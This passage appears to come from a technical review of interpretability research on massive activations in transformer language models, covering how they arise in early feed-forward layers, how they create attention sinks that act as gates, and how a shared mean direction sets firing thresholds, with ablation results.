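where $h$ is the layer's normalized input, $s$ is a trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ is a constant. The affected coordinates share almost the same $s$, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

If SiLU left its input unchanged, the cosine and the length ratio would both be 1. Mao and colleagues conclude that only Llama-2-7B comes close, so the assumption cannot explain massive activations in general. Their objection is sound for the layer as a whole, but the cosine and ratio cover thousands of units, so it is weaker for the one to three units that produce most of the massive activation. In Mao and colleagues' own theorem, SiLU leaves the input of those few units nearly unchanged once the coordinate is large enough.

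Both accounts therefore predict quadratic growth, but they differ on whether the sign of $s$ matters. A pure square responds equally to $s$ and $-s$, while SiLU blocks one of the two. Consistent with this blocking, massive activations disappeared when coordinate 894 was strongly negative. The accounts also differ on whether the trigger is a coordinate or a direction. The two descriptions would be equivalent in Llama-2-7B if $s$ lay almost along the axis of coordinate 310. The overwriting result hints that the trigger in Llama-3.2-1B includes other coordinates.

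Training experiments show that massive activations do not require gated feed-forward layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The largest activation was 3,818 with the usual gated units, 3,369 with simpler ungated ones, and 637 when attention layers replaced all feed-forward layers. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) also found massive activations in an ungated feed-forward network, but leaves open why they arise at particular tokens and layers.

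### The layer where massive activations emerge

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to one early layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. Its position ranges from layer 2 to layer 7 across the ten models they list. Their main example is layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the first token's vector grows abruptly.

Shi and colleagues give the normalization before the feed-forward layer a larger role in producing massive activations than Mao and colleagues do. At layer 7, the first token's normalized vector is concentrated on coordinates with large gains, so it enters the feed-forward layer with a much larger norm than other tokens' vectors. When Shi and colleagues removed this normalization, massive activations still formed but were much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward layer, large values still appeared in the middle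 layers but faded later. This suggests that other layers can also start a massive activation but do not sustain it.

These findings are compatible with a gating coordinate. Mao and colleagues measured coordinate 894 after the gain, so the gain may account for part of its value of 8.8. Comparing that value with the one before the gain would show how much.

Studies sometimes differ on the layer where the first jump occurs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both place it in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B and layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B. But for Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues report layer 6, while Mao and colleagues report layer 2 for the DeepSeek model fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, since An and colleagues found that it barely moves outliers in Llama-2 and Mistral. The two criteria may detect different stages of the growth.

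### A switch that responds to position

The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer's output there is a fixed linear function of the token's own normalized vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this function moves the vector towards the trigger direction. Across seven models, at least 98.4% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so later in the text. Full stops and line breaks can also produce massive activations this way because they attend mostly to themselves in some early attention heads.

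The switch is therefore on at the start of almost any text. It distinguishes the first position from later ones, but it carries no information about whether a frequent or a rare token fits the context. Any influence that depends on the context must come from how later positions use the first token.

### From massive activations to attention heads

Massive activations affect later computation by helping to create attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, An and colleagues found that the queries and keys of tokens with massive activations line up on two of their coordinates, 58 and 122, which raises the attention score.

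Let $\alpha$ be the share of attention that a head gives to the first token, $v_1$ the first token's value vector (which is small, as in other sinks), and $\bar v$ the weighted average of the other value vectors. The head's output is

$$\alpha v_1+(1-\alpha)\,\bar v\;\approx\;(1-\alpha)\,\bar v .$$

An and colleagues report that the share varies between 20% and 95%. As it rises, the factor on the information from the rest of the text falls from 0.8 to 0.05. This is gating, since the factor multiplies whatever the head has collected. The query at the later position controls the gate by setting $\alpha$, while the massive activation supplies a nearly constant key.

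(Researchers do not all accept that heads use sinks to do nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists this idea alongside accounts based on outlier circuits and implicit attention biases.)

Training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that the large value is not essential, even as a fixed part. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
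|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Attention gate that depends on the hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gate with constant values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

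With the two extra normalizations, massive activations shrank greatly but sinks stayed common. In the last row, massive activations grew tenfold while sinks became rare. An explicit gate removed most sinks only when it depended on the current hidden state, which supports the view that sinks provide a variable factor. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these runs, so a model trained from scratch does not need either phenomenon.

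### How far the effect on logits has been measured

Massive activations at the first token affect the logits at later positions only through attention. Mao and colleagues traced the effect of coordinate 894 as far as the attention in the next layer, but did not measure logits or loss.

In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues set some coordinates of the first token's state to zero before attention, from the emergence layer onwards. The table gives accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two possible answers per question.

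| Coordinates set to zero | PIQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3 |
| Those with the largest gains | 81.0 |
| Random ones | 56.0 |
| Those with the largest activations | 49.2 |

Removing the largest activations lowered the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. Zeroing the whole state lowered average accuracy on five tests from 64.4% to 37.9%, but fine-tuning the model with the state zeroed throughout raised it to 62.2%. A trained model thus depends heavily on this state, but further training can make up for most of its loss.

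Neither accuracy nor perplexity, the main measure in the earlier zeroing experiments, shows which logits changed. One could overwrite coordinate 894 with a strongly negative value and record every logit at later positions. Repeating this with all attention weights held at their original values would show how much of the change depends on attention sinks. Comparing the changed logits with token frequencies would test whether weaker sinks push the model towards its default distribution or away from it.

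### The mean direction as a firing threshold

Tuomi's evidence, from a single-author preprint of September 2026, concerns a component that is present at nearly all tokens. A unit's average input splits exactly into two parts,

$$w\cdot\bar h+\beta ,$$

where $w$ holds the unit's input weights, $\bar h$ is the average normalized vector over a text collection, and $\beta$ is the unit's learned bias. In layer 10 of Phi-2, the median of the first part is −1.23 and the median bias is −0.02. The average vector, which every token shares, therefore does the work one might expect the bias to do. The typical unit is active at only 7.6% of positions, compared with 48% before training.

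Tuomi tested this causally by changing the component of the residual stream along its mean direction and counting the feed-forward activations above 0.5. The table gives approximate results for layer 10, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original next-token probabilities.

| Change to the mean component | Activations above 0.5 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0 |
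| Removed | 9.7% | 0.52 |
| Doubled | 0.2% | 0.06 |
| Left alone; same amount removed along a random direction | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| Moved onto a random direction | 8.8% | 0.48 |
| Moved onto layer 18's mean direction | 1.3% | 0.004 |

Removing the component raised firing about ninefold. An untrained copy of the model showed almost no change, so the dependence is learned. Firing rose almost as much when Tuomi moved the component onto a random direction, which keeps the vector's length nearly the same, so a smaller LayerNorm denominator cannot explain the rise. Layer 18's mean direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with layer 10's, worked almost as well as the original.

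Removal at layer 6 alone gave a divergence of 1.43. Removal at all measured layers from 6 onwards gave a divergence of 4.38 and raised the loss by 4.75, which is equivalent to dividing the correct token's probability by about 116. In a smaller test with 16 sentences, removal at layer 16 raised the loss by 0.94 where the model was uncertain and by only 0.04 where it was confident.

This is mainly evidence for gating by a direction rather than by large coordinates. The twenty largest last-layer outlier coordinates hold only 10% to 23% of the mean direction's squared length, which is well above the 0.8% expected from an even spread but still a minority. Judging by the reported overlap, only two to five of them are among the mean direction's own twenty largest coordinates. Tuomi adds that this separation may be specific to Phi-2, since the mean concentrates on massive-activation coordinates in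 some other models. Removing only the part of the mean that lies on outlier coordinates would show how much of the effect comes from them.

A threshold also differs from a gate that opens and closes with the context. At layer 8, the mean component's standard deviation is about 12% of its average, so removing the component entirely is a far larger change than its normal variation. However, random variation along the mean direction is 8 to 42 times as harmful as equally strong variation along a random direction. Fixing the component at its average would show whether its natural variation helps the model or is only noise.

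Text that repeats a single token takes the model far outside this normal range without any editing. The vector entering LayerNorm becomes much longer, the mean component after normalization shrinks from 7.1 to 1.0 at layer 24, and the share of active units rises from 9% to 79%. Tuomi attributes this rise to the smaller mean component. LayerNorm's division alone cannot explain it, because dividing shrinks a unit's other inputs by the same factor and so leaves the sign of their sum unchanged, apart from the effect of the small biases. Whatever lengthens the vector must also push many units towards firing. If that addition lies on a few coordinates, it would connect this result to outliers more directly than the mean direction does.

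The removal test gave similar results in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the share of active units rose by 32 and 30 percentage points. In a wider comparison, the average input is negative in six of eight models. In the other two, both OPT models, the LayerNorm bias almost exactly cancels the residual stream's contribution. The test that moves the component onto other directions was run only on layer 10 of Phi-2.
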